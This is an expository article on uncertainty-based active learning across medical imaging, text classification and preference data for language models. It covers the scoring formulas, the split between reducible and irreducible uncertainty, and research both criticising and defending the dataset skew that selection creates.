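# Uncertainty-driven labeling in medicine, content moderation and science: skewed datasets and lessons for human feedback

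## How a model chooses what people label

Active learning builds a training set by having a model pick cases for people to label, train on those labels, and pick again. Researchers and companies use it where unlabeled data are plentiful but labels are expensive, as with medical scans, telescope images, posts that may break a platform's rules and, more recently, pairs of answers from a language model. The most common version is uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases where the current model's predictions are least certain. Settles (2009) explains in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that a model that chooses its own training data should need fewer labels to reach a given accuracy. However, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) point out in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* that the training data then no longer follow the distribution of the population.

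People accept this drawback in medicine because labeling is expensive. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2023) report in *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* that a radiologist needs about 60 minutes per patient to outline a brain tumor by hand, and that the median hourly rate of a US radiologist is $219. At those rates, one pass over the 1,251 annotated patients in BraTS 2021, a public collection of brain tumor scans, would cost roughly $274,000. The total is often higher because several doctors mark the same case to even out individual bias. Crowd workers cost less, but they tend to produce worse annotations.

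### One round on a pool of scans

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 unlabeled brain scans, called the pool, and can pay for 1,000 labels. Each scan should get one of three labels: tumor, abscess (a pocket of infection) or neither.

An untrained model produces meaningless scores, so the hospital starts with a random batch. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) started its text experiments with a random 2.5% of the pool, which here would be 250 scans. Radiologists label these, and the engineers train a first model on them. For each of the remaining 9,750 scans, the model outputs three probabilities, one per label, and a formula turns them into a single score. The engineers rank the scans by score and send the top 250 to the radiologists. Those scans move from the pool to the labeled set, and the engineers train a new model on all 500. Two more rounds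 use up the labeling budget.

Retraining a deep network after every label takes too long, so engineers usually select the highest-scoring cases in one batch, as *BatchBALD* (2019) describes. But twenty nearly identical scans can all score high, and the hospital then pays to have all twenty labeled.

To find out whether the model's choices helped, the hospital needs a random baseline, which is a model trained on the same number of labels for scans drawn at random from the same pool. Settles gives two small examples of this comparison. With 400 artificial points in two overlapping clusters, a simple classifier trained on 30 random labels correctly classified 70% of the remaining points, and one trained on 30 labels chosen by uncertainty correctly classified 90%. On 2,000 internet postings about baseball or hockey, accuracy after 30 labels was 73% with random choice and 81% with uncertainty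 sampling. Settles picked both examples to illustrate the idea, so they are weak evidence of how often such gains occur.

Most published comparisons are simulations. Lowell and colleagues, for instance, took datasets that already had labels, hid the labels, and revealed each one when the model selected it. Because the labels already exist, it is easy to run a random baseline too. A hospital that selects cases this way to save on labeling would have to buy a second set of labels to make the same comparison.

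### The scores

Three scores use only the probabilities from one model. Here p₁ is the highest probability and p₂ is the second highest. The table applies each score to two scans. On scan A, the model gives tumor and abscess about equal probabilities and "neither" a probability close to zero. On scan B, it gives tumor a slightly higher probability than the other two options, and none of the three is close to zero.

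| Score | Formula | Scan A (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | Scan B (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − p₁, highest first | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Margin | p₁ − p₂, lowest first | 0.01 | 0.10 | A |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, highest first | 1.07 bits | 1.57 bits | B |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 bits when one label has probability 1, and 1 bit when two labels each have probability 0.5. With only two possible labels, the three scores rank cases identically, and the case with probabilities closest to 0.5 ranks as most uncertain. With three or more labels, the scores can disagree, as they do here, so which scan is "the most uncertain" depends on the formula.

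Errors in the model's probabilities also affect all three. Deep networks are often overconfident, and Wang and colleagues warn that a network may output 0.99 for a scan where 0.6 would be right. That scan then drops to the bottom of the ranking, even though the model has not learned to classify it reliably.

Using several models gets around part of this. Lowell and colleagues built a committee of ten, each trained on a different random resample of the labeled data, and selected the cases on which the ten predictions differed most. A cheaper route runs one network several times with random parts of it switched off. Their measure of disagreement for text classification was the average distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between each member's prediction and the committee's average prediction:

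disagreement = (1/C) Σ_c Σ_j p_c(j) log₂ [ p_c(j) / p̄(j) ]

Here C is the number of committee members, p_c(j) is the probability that member c gives to label j, and p̄(j) is the average of that probability over the committee. The expression simplifies to the entropy of the average prediction minus the average of the members' entropies.

### Doubt that labels can remove, and doubt that they cannot

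That second form matters because "unsure" can mean two things. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but they could look up the word in a dictionary and have no way to find out the result of the toss in advance. Uncertainty is called reducible, or epistemic, if more labels would remove it. It is irreducible, or aleatoric, if it would remain however many labels people collected, because the case is ambiguous or the labelers disagree.

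A small committee makes the difference concrete. Five models look at a scan and each gives a probability that it shows a tumor.

- The unanimous committee gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5.
- The divided committee gives 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95.

Both committees' predictions average 0.5, so the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and least confidence, margin and entropy each give the two scans the same score. The disagreement score differs because it subtracts the average entropy of the members' own predictions from that 1 bit. Every member of the unanimous committee has an entropy of 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 1 = 0. The members of the divided committee have entropies of 0.29, 0.72, 1, 0.72 and 0.29 bits, which average 0.60, so the score is 1 − 0.60, or about 0.40 bits.

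Those 0.40 bits are the information the label is expected to give about which model is right. Suppose all five members start with equal trust, 20% each, and the radiologist answers "tumor". Bayes' rule changes the trust to 2%, 8%, 20%, 32% and 38%, and the weighted prediction rises from 0.5 to about 0.73. The entropy of the trust falls from 2.32 bits to 1.93, a drop of 0.40. The answer "no tumor" reverses the order of the five percentages and lowers the entropy by the same amount. In the unanimous committee, neither answer favors any member over another, so the label gives no information about which model is right.

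Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, turned this equality into a practical method called BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. What they wanted was the case whose label would most reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, θ:

H[θ | data] − (expected H[θ | data and the new label])

For a model with many parameters that is usually impossible to compute directly. But the information that a label carries about the parameters equals the information that the parameters carry about the label, so the same number comes out of the predictions alone:

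H[label | data] − (average over θ of H[label | θ])

The first term is high when the overall prediction is uncertain, and the second is low when each plausible model is confident. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which applied the score to telescope images of galaxies, calls the cases that score highest "confident disagreement".

There are good reasons to be careful about calling the 0.40 bits *the* reducible uncertainty and the remaining 0.60 bits irreducible, as many papers do.

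The split between uncertainty that more labels can reduce and uncertainty they can't depends on what data the model is given. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data record one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. If a tumor and an abscess look alike on one type of MRI image, more labels on that type won't separate them, but a second type of image might.

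The split also depends on where new labels come from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple constructed example. All the training data come from one region, where labels are coin flips. In a second region, which the training data never reach, a hidden bit determines the labels. The information score for a case in the second region stays at 1 bit no matter how much training data is added, but one label from that region reduces it to 0. For the hospital, this would mean that the scans missing from the pool can matter more than the number of labels.

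Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) add in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the BALD score only estimates how far uncertainty would fall in the long run, and can be badly off. They interpret it as a rough measure of how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. Interpreted this way, it is still useful for choosing data, though it is not the best choice when the goal is accurate predictions.

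The score also behaves oddly as a measure of ignorance. If a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, we know almost nothing about the coin, yet the formula gives about 0.28 bits, less than for the divided committee. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among several known flaws and splits the variance of the prediction instead. For the divided committee, the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.117 comes from differences between the members. The paper also notes, citing Tomov and colleagues, that existing estimators do little better than chance when the cases themselves are ambiguous.

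And a real committee may not represent the plausible models at all. Young proves that under one kind of training the members converge on the same answer, so disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty does not change. Under another kind, where each network fits its training data exactly, the disagreement reflects the random numbers the networks started from, at a scale the engineer sets. Practical training lies between these two, so it seems fair to treat committee disagreement as a useful hint, but someone has to check its reliability for each task. Most medical imaging work avoids the problem by not separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues consider them difficult to separate and doubt that doing so helps in practice.

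### Labels that compare two answers

The labels used to train language models are usually comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence, in which developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. Writing ideal answers is slow, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer, so in the next stage people only choose the better of two responses. In one example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements, a person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person prefers that answer. The prompt, the two responses and the person's choice make up a preference pair.

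A reward model learns from many such pairs to give each response a score, r. It is typically a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to maximize the probability of the choices people made. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter.

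Developers then train the policy, the language model that writes the responses, to earn high scores. They subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the model they started with, because otherwise the policy can learn to write responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. For a given penalty strength β, the policy that best trades score against drift has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solving that for r gives

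r(A) = β log [ π(A) / π₀(A) ] + a constant for the prompt

where π(A) is the policy's probability of writing A and π₀(A) is the starting model's. The constant is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the two models' probabilities and minimize directly on the preference pairs, where A is the preferred response:

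loss = −log σ( β log [π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log [π(B)/π₀(B)] )

Active learning applies to preference comparisons with little change, since a pair of responses is a case with two possible labels. Houlsby and colleagues extended BALD to preferences in 2011. Liu and colleagues show that, under Bradley–Terry, a comparison is most informative about the reward model when the two responses differ a lot in their features and the predicted choice is not close to certain. The two kinds of doubt also carry over. A reward model may predict 0.5 because its training data contained nothing like the two responses or because people split evenly over them, and a single reward model gives the same number in both cases.

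### Pools that exist and pools that a model writes

Hospital scans, galaxy images and social network posts exist before anyone trains a model on them. In these found pools, selection determines which cases get labels but doesn't otherwise change the pool. If a hospital's archive leaves out some group of patients, a random sample drawn from it as a baseline will leave them out too.

In a generated pool, a model produces the candidates. Settles recounts that in 1992 Baum and Lang let a learning program compose images of handwritten characters for people to label, but many of the images contained no recognizable character. The method worked better when no person had to interpret the generated examples. In 2004 King and colleagues had a "robot scientist" design and run its own growth experiments on yeast, at about a hundredth of the material cost of randomly generated experiments. Similarly,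 chemists now use a simulation to generate arrangements of atoms and run an accurate quantum calculation on the selected ones.

Preference data mix the two. The prompts may come from real users, but the policy generates the responses, and these change after each round of training. A random baseline here means a random sample of the pairs the policy produces at the time. Comparing the selected pairs with this baseline shows the skew that selection added, but not any skew in the responses themselves, because the baseline shares it.

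## The view that choosing by uncertainty damages datasets

Critics of uncertainty sampling argue that it can produce a worse training set than labeling the same number of cases at random. One reason they give is that the model can be confidently wrong about groups of cases. These cases never rank near the top, so nobody labels them or discovers the mistake. The other reason is that the model can't learn some cases at all. It stays uncertain about them no matter how many of them people label, so they keep returning to the top and use up the labeling budget.

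### Four groups on a line

*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives the standard example of an overlooked group. Every case is a point on a line, labeled − or +. The points fall into four groups that hold, from left to right, 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the data. Group 1 is all −, and groups 2 and 4 are all +. Group 3, near the middle of the line, is − in its left half and + in its right half. For the hospital, the line could be the brightness of a spot on a scan, with healthy scans mostly on the left and tumors mostly on the right. Group 2 would then be a rare, unusually dark type of tumor.

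The model is a single threshold that predicts − for everything to its left and + for everything to its right. No threshold classifies every point correctly, because group 2 lies to the left of some − points. The table compares two thresholds.

| Group | Share of data | True label | Threshold in the middle of group 3 | Threshold between groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | − | right | right |
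| 2 | 5% | + | wrong | right |
| 3, left half | 2.5% | − | right | wrong |
| 3, right half | 2.5% | + | right | right |
| 4 | 45% | + | right | right |
| Total error | | | 5% | 2.5% |

The best possible threshold has an error of 2.5%, but uncertainty sampling can settle on one with an error of 5%. Suppose the first few random labels all come from groups 1 and 4, which hold 90% of the data. Training puts the threshold about halfway between the rightmost − and the leftmost +, which is inside group 3. The most uncertain point is the one nearest the threshold, so it is in group 3 too. A − label moves the threshold right, and a + label moves it left. Each new label narrows the range until the threshold sits where group 3 changes from − to +. Group 2 stays far from the threshold, so the model confidently predicts − for it and no radiologist ever looks at its scans.

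More labels don't help, because they all go to group 3, which always has another point closer to the threshold than anything in group 2. Dasgupta and Hsu call such a method inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't reach the best available classifier even with infinitely many labels. Labeling randomly chosen points would reach it. A large random sample contains about twice as many points from group 2 as from the left half of group 3, so the threshold with the fewest mistakes on the sample is also the one with the fewest mistakes overall.

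The word "always" assumes an endless supply of points. In a pool of 10,000, group 3 has 500 members, and once people have labeled them all, the nearest remaining points may be in group 2. The model would then need more than 250 labels from group 2 before the better threshold made fewer mistakes on the labeled data, because 250 labeled − points from group 3 count against it. The total would be over 750 labels, whereas a random sample of 200 would usually have been enough to find the right threshold.

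The example also needs a starting sample that misses group 2. Twenty random labels miss it 36% of the time, but the hospital's first 250 would almost certainly include some of it, and the threshold would usually start in the right place. Smaller groups are more likely to be missed. If a type of tumor makes up 0.1% of the pool, a random sample of 250 scans will miss it 78% of the time. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse for real data with many features, where groups are easier to overlook.

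The selection rule also matters. The rule in the example calculates confidence from one fitted threshold, although the first labels are compatible with any threshold between groups 1 and 4. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a method that keeps every plausible threshold and requests a label wherever any two disagree. They disagree about group 2, so people label it. An ordinary committee would request labels for group 2 only if its thresholds were spread over the whole gap. Ten thresholds, each set midway between the nearest − and +, would mostly fall near the middle and give group 2 the same wrong label.

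Dasgupta objects to a common way of doing active learning, but he thinks careful versions can still save labels. The saving is limited when even the best classifier makes mistakes. If its error rate is ν, finding a classifier with an error rate within a small ε of that takes on the order of ν/ε² random labels in the worst case, and no active method can guarantee doing it with fewer than about ν²/ε². When ν is 2.5%, the guaranteed saving is therefore at most 40-fold, ignoring constants.

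A more flexible model could classify all four groups correctly, but it would still need labels from group 2. Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, sketch the same failure for a classifier that can learn several boundaries. If the starting sample leaves out a cluster, nothing in the labeled data would lead the classifier to put a boundary near it.

### Missed clusters in real text

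News stories on one topic often form several clusters with different vocabularies. A classifier can learn to recognize one cluster well while rejecting the others. Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen (2007), in *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints*, call this the missed cluster effect. In their earlier experiments on Reuters news, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters after 100 rounds of active learning.

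The 2007 experiments covered 43 Reuters categories, each starting from five relevant and five irrelevant stories. In the category for war and civil war, a classifier trained with uncertainty sampling found 54% of the relevant stories after 200 rounds, while one trained on all the labels found 77%. The actively trained classifier was still fairly precise, since 83% of the stories it marked as relevant were relevant.

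We can't tell from that comparison how much of the shortfall came from the selection rule, because one classifier had far more labels than the other. In a more informative comparison, Velipasaoglu and colleagues ran 50 ordinary rounds, then restricted the choice to stories containing at least one of ten words typical of the labeled set, hoping to reach clusters that shared some vocabulary with the known ones. The share of relevant war stories that the classifier found rose to about 69%. Averaged over all 43 categories, the relative improvement was only 5.1%, and the rarest categories didn't benefit at all. The original rule was therefore responsible for some of the missed stories, but we would need a random baseline to tell whether it did worse than chance.

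Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen (2006), in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification*, argue that the skew also makes it hard to tell whether the classifier has learned a category at all. They found no general, efficient way around this, but they describe several situations in which active learning still works.

Tomanek and colleagues tested the effect of the starting sample. They mixed news with biomedical text so that no sentence mentioned both a person and a cancer. They then trained a model to find both types of mention, starting with 20 sentences that contained neither. In one run, the model focused on cancers and missed people until it had received labels for more than 4,000 individual words. When it selected whole sentences instead, the delay was almost 30,000 words. Stopping before then would have produced a model that recognized cancers reasonably well but did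 not recognize people at all.

Classes are less likely to be missed in most real text. In the news collection that Tomanek and colleagues used, 31% of the sentences that mention a person also mention an organization. A model that selects sentences because it is uncertain about person names will therefore also pick up organizations, and Tomanek and colleagues found that this usually prevents missed classes. They attribute missed classes to a poor starting sample combined with a selection rule that only refines the class boundaries the model already has.

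When the cases of interest are extremely rare, a poor starting sample is hard to avoid. Josh Attenberg and Foster Provost raised this objection in *Why Label When You Can Search?* (2010), which dealt with keeping advertisements off objectionable web pages. If one page in 10,000 is objectionable, 250 random labels have about a 2.5% chance of including even one, and without one the model has no boundary to be uncertain about. Attenberg and Provost suggested paying people to search for examples instead. Under extreme imbalance this clearly beat active learning, though the best choice depends on the cost of a search relative to a label. A year later, their paper *Inactive Learning?* described practical difficulties that had kept many organizations from using active learning at all. Uncertainty sampling did better than search, however, in one example from *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for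 early stage interactive text classification*, a later simulation of an expert labeling documents. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.912 with uncertainty sampling, 0.841 with search and 0.831 with random choice. F1 combines the share of relevant documents that a classifier finds with the share of its finds that are relevant.

### Questions that the model cannot learn to answer

Labeling a group of cases does little good if the model can't learn from them, and Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy for missed groups can take most of its labels from such a group. They divide the pool into clusters and take more labels from clusters in which the labels are mixed. Suppose there are two clusters of equal size, and the less common label makes up 5% of cluster A and 50% of cluster B. Their rule takes ten times as many labels from B, so out of 110 labels A gets 10, whereas random choice would give it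 about 55. If nothing in the data separates the two labels in B, the labels taken from B are wasted, while more labels from A might have made it possible to divide A into two pure groups.

In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found something similar on a much larger scale. They studied visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image, such as "What is on the shelf?" They tested 8 selection methods on 5 models and 4 datasets, which ranged from about 4,000 questions on food to 900,000 computer-generated questions. The 8 appear to include random choice. The others were least confidence, entropy, two methods that run a network several times with random parts switched off (one of them BALD), and three that select cases unlike those already labeled.

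None of the methods consistently beat random choice. On a small set of sports questions, least confidence did slightly better than random with one model, but every active method did worse than random with LXMERT, the largest model. The researchers varied the starting sample from 5% to 50% of the pool, so a poor starting sample is unlikely to explain the results. Part of the reason was that extra labels improved accuracy very little. On the largest set of human-written questions, going from 200,000 to 400,000 labels raised accuracy by only 2%.

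Karamcheti and colleagues drew dataset maps to find out what the methods were selecting. They trained a model on the entire labeled pool and, during training, repeatedly recorded the probability it gave to each question's correct answer. The map plots each question by the average of those probabilities and how much they varied. A question with a high average and little variation is easy. If the probability varies a lot, the model answers the question well at some points in training and badly at others. If the probability stays low, the model never learns the answer.

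Karamcheti and colleagues found 25–30% of the questions in this last corner of the map, and few had wrong labels. They looked at 100 random examples from each of two datasets, and all of them belonged to a few recognizable groups. Some questions required reading a word on a car or a wall. Some needed outside knowledge, such as what the symbol on a car's hood stands for. Others had several correct answers or required more reasoning steps than the models could manage. The researchers call these questions collective outliers because a single one may look normal, but together they differ from the rest of the data.

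The active methods selected many of these questions early and moved to easier ones only as the supply ran down. Random selection took them in proportion to their share of the pool, so the selection rules caused this skew. Even BALD, which should skip cases that no label can clarify, selected them. The likely reason is that the repeated runs disagreed about questions that none of them could answer, and the score doesn't separate this from disagreement that a label would settle.

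Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the questions with the lowest product of average probability and variability and reran the experiment. With half of the pool removed, active selection was two to three times as label-efficient as random choice from the same reduced pool. The advantage was smaller with a quarter removed, and smaller still with a tenth removed. This is good evidence that the pool's contents determine whether active learning helps, but it doesn't quite prove that the outliers were the only problem. Outliers made up at most 30% of the pool, so removing half of it must have removed many other questions too. Some of these were probably very easy questions, which also have a low product because their probabilities hardly vary.

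The maps can't be used to clean a pool before labeling, because drawing one requires the correct answers. Whether a question is "unlearnable" can also depend on the model. A question with several right answers will stay ambiguous for any model, but a question about the word on a car is unlearnable only for a model that can't read text in images.

Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, repeated the analysis on text. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They combined three datasets into a pool of 60,000 sentence pairs and trained RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on 500 labels at first, increasing to 4,000. Again, no method consistently beat random choice, and the uncertainty methods selected more hard-to-learn examples than random choice did.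 This time, however, the uncertainty methods selected easy examples first and hard ones later, perhaps because a model trained on 500 labels can't yet distinguish between them.

When Snijders and colleagues removed the hard-to-learn examples, the uncertainty methods recovered, but by varying amounts. On a fourth dataset, outside the pool, selection by entropy reached 77.8% accuracy against 74.2% for random choice, compared with 75.6% and 74.4% before the removal. On the three datasets that made up the pool, most differences from random choice after the removal were under one percentage point, about as much as repeated runs of the same method differed. They also found that hard examples are not always harmful. In two of the pooled datasets, the hardest examples often had wrong labels or no clear answer. In the third, more of them were sound but required skills such as arithmetic with dates.

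### Results on the other side

The strongest contrary result comes from Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019), in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*. They ran 2,304 experiments on eight collections of news, reviews and other texts, the largest with 3.6 million items. They looked for the faults critics had described and compared FastText, which learns numerical representations of words, with naive Bayes, an older method based on word counts.

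In experiments with the FastText classifier, uncertainty sampling beat random choice in every case, whether it selected texts in a few large batches or many small ones. The starting sample made almost no difference. On one set of Yelp reviews, runs from different starting samples had 43% of their selected reviews in common, compared with 44% for runs from the same sample and about 1% expected by chance. With naive Bayes, different starting samples led to an overlap of only 16%, and the selected data sometimes produced a worse classifier than random data.

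Prabhu and colleagues also checked whether the selection favored some classes over others. Individual batches chosen by naive Bayes were often lopsided, but the final training sets were close to balanced for both models. The selected texts were closer to the boundaries between classes than a random sample would be. On Sogou News, a Chinese news dataset, they included 71% of the examples that determined the boundaries of a separate classifier (a support vector machine), compared with 9% for random choice. Prabhu and colleagues consider this skew desirable.

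These findings make it hard to argue that uncertainty sampling generally damages text datasets. They are weaker evidence about missed regions, because all eight collections had equally common classes and the researchers excluded settings in which new classes or new types of case appear. A training set with balanced classes can also miss a whole group. In the four-group example, the labels from the middle of group 3 are half − and half +, so the training set would look balanced while containing nothing from group 2. FastText is also a very small model by current standards, and Prabhu and colleagues leave open whether other deep models behave the same way.

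Average accuracy, which most studies report, is also a poor way to detect missed groups. In the four-group example, the entire failure lowers it by only 2.5 percentage points. Recent comparisons are therefore limited evidence, even where they favor uncertainty sampling. In one experiment in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), random choice ended at 61.9% accuracy, while two uncertainty methods, least confidence and margin, both reached 63.4%. A method based only on variety reached 64.0%, and one that combines variety with uncertainty reached 64.6%. Uncertainty sampling improved on random choice, but covering the pool more evenly, as the critics advise, did slightly better.

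Other recent tests found little or no gain. *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem* (2025) used committees to choose materials for a model that predicts how much energy it takes to form them. For two common methods based on decision trees, choosing materials at random worked at least as well as choosing those on which the committee disagreed most. For language models of up to 7 billion parameters, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from choosing preference data by uncertainty.

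## The view that the skew is useful and can be corrected

Defenders of uncertainty sampling think the skew is part of why it works. A model learns little from typical cases once it gets them right, so a dataset full of borderline cases can be better for training than a representative one. Where the skew does cause harm, they argue, engineers can correct it by giving more weight to labels from cases that were less likely to be selected, provided they know each case's chance of selection.

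### Steps toward fewer mistakes

A classifier's error rate is hard to minimize directly. Moving the boundary a tiny distance usually changes no predictions on the training set, so the error rate doesn't show which way to move it. Engineers therefore minimize a smoother substitute, usually logistic loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, 0.7 when it is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. On randomly sampled data, a few confident mistakes can therefore dominate training, even if correcting them means getting many other cases wrong.

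Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss*, show that uncertainty sampling in effect changes the model's objective to minimizing the number of mistakes. In the earlier threshold model, − might outnumber + by six to four among the scans right around the threshold. The model gives each of these scans a probability of about 0.5, so each label pushes the threshold with about the same force. Six labels push it right for every four that push it left, so it moves right. This changes nearby predictions from + to −, which corrects about six mistakes for every four it creates.

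Mussmann and Liang prove a general version of this. If people label only cases close to the boundary, the average training step is a step of gradient descent on a slightly smoothed version of the error rate. The boundary therefore moves, on average, in a direction that reduces mistakes, even though training still minimizes logistic loss.

This helps explain a surprising result from Lewis and Gale, who introduced uncertainty sampling in 1994. For 6 of 10 text categories, a classifier trained on 999 selected texts had a higher average F-score than one trained on all 319,463.

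The same proof explains the failures. Gradient descent only goes downhill from where it starts, so it can stop in a valley that isn't the lowest one. In Dasgupta and Hsu's four groups, the threshold in the middle of group 3 has an error of 5%. Moving it left raises the error to 7.5% at the edge of group 3 before the error falls to 2.5% on the far side of group 2, so a method that never goes uphill won't reach the better threshold.

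Mussmann and Liang built a similar trap with four clusters of points. Four straight boundaries, with errors of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, were each better than any boundary close to them. Starting from two labeled points, uncertainty sampling ended at each of the four in different runs, while random choice ended at about 20% error. They also tested 22 real datasets with starting samples of 2 to 7,000 cases. On most of these datasets, uncertainty sampling ended with a higher average error than random choice for most sizes of starting sample. Larger starting samples lowered both the average error and its spread. These experiments therefore don't show that the skew usually helps, although the theory shows how it can.

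Liu and Li (2023), in *Understanding Uncertainty Sampling via Equivalent Loss*, extend the idea to rules that select each case with a probability that depends on the model's uncertainty. Such a rule multiplies a case's average effect on the model by its chance of selection. Suppose that chance is the least-confidence score, 1 − p₁. Under logistic loss, the strength of the effect is 1 minus the probability the model gives the case's label, which is 0.5 for a borderline case and 0.99 for a mistake made with 99% confidence. Multiplying by the chance of selection gives 0.25 and about 0.01, so the borderline case now has about 25 times as much influence as the confident mistake. Reducing the mistake's influence is an advantage if the case is a mislabeled scan, but it is the harm critics warn about if the case is a rare type of tumor.

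Liu and Li prove an upper bound on the error of uncertainty sampling when the resulting objective has no false minima, meaning local minima that aren't global. The bound's main term is no larger than that of the matching bound for random sampling with the same expected number of labels. This doesn't guarantee that uncertainty sampling will do as well as random sampling, because the actual errors could lie anywhere below the two bounds. They also describe combinations of rule and loss that produce false minima.

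### Larger savings on easier tasks

In *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018), Mussmann and Liang measured how many labels the skew can save. They divided the number of random labels needed to reach a given error by the number of selected labels needed to reach it. They started with all 7,968 datasets on OpenML, a public collection, and kept 21 that were large, real and suitable for logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Each run began with 100 random labels and ended at 1,000.

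The savings were largest on datasets where the final error was low. Across the datasets, the correlation between the saving and the inverse of the error rate was 0.79. Where the error was below 10%, uncertainty sampling needed at most a third as many labels as random sampling.

The explanation is that random choice wastes labels on cases the model already gets right. In logistic regression, the information a label gives about the boundary is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of the two labels. That is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If most of the pool is easy, most random labels are of the second kind. The saving is roughly

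0.25 / (average of p(1 − p) over the pool)

If the model's probabilities are right on average, the denominator lies between half the error rate and the full error rate, so the saving is between 1/(4 × error) and 1/(2 × error). For an error of 2.5%, that means 10 to 20 times fewer labels, which fits the 40-fold limit from Dasgupta's bounds. For an error of 30%, the saving is at most 1.7-fold. For judgments on which people often disagree, the saving would probably be closer to 1.7-fold, because no classifier can predict them well.

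The proof assumes that selected and random labels eventually lead to the same classifier, and it includes a small share of random labels. It therefore shows how much labeling uncertainty sampling saves if the skew does no lasting harm, but not under what conditions that holds. Mussmann and Liang left out two datasets on which uncertainty sampling beat training on the full set by at least one percentage point, so their 21 datasets exclude some of its best results.

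Mussmann and Dasgupta (2022), in *Constants Matter*, found a limit to the gains from active learning even in a very favorable setting, logistic regression on points spread evenly over a sphere. With either active learning or random sampling, ten times as many labels cut the excess error (the error above the best achievable rate) to about a tenth. For the same number of labels, the excess error with active learning is roughly that of random sampling multiplied by the best achievable error rate. They suggest looking for problems where that factor is favorable rather than hoping for gains everywhere.

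### Why the skew hurts a straight line and can help a neural network

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long a radiologist needs to read a scan. Of 100 scans, 90 are routine and take 10 minutes each, and 10 are difficult and take 60 minutes each, so the average is 15 minutes. The selection rule picks five of each. A model that must give the same answer for every scan would learn to predict 35 minutes. To correct this, the engineers can count each routine scan 18 times (90/5) and each difficult scan twice (10/5), which brings the average back to 15.

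A flexible model doesn't have this problem. It can learn to predict 10 minutes for routine scans and 60 for difficult ones, and the proportion of each in its training data hardly matters.

Farquhar and colleagues found this difference in their experiments. They fitted a straight line to curved data after selecting mostly unusual points, and the line was far from the one the whole pool would have given. With corrective weights, the two lines nearly matched. They then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognize handwritten digits. The weights slightly increased the loss on test images and reduced accuracy by somewhat more. In variations with a different type of network, balanced classes or pictures of clothing, the weights made no difference or made the results slightly worse.

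They attribute this to a second bias, which comes from overfitting. A flexible network fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so its training loss is lower than its loss on new cases. Selection has the opposite effect, because the selected cases are harder than average. For example, if the loss on new scans is 0.50, overfitting might lower the training loss to 0.30, and a surplus of difficult scans might raise it back to 0.50. Weights that remove the effect of selection leave the effect of overfitting uncorrected.

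Farquhar and colleagues measured both effects. For the straight line, overfitting was small compared with the selection bias. For the digits, the two were similar in size and opposite in sign. For the clothing images, overfitting was much larger, so correcting the selection bias could not make much difference. They describe the skew as an improvised form of regularization, a set of techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. They recommend correcting the skew when there is little overfitting or when the classes are very unequal in size.

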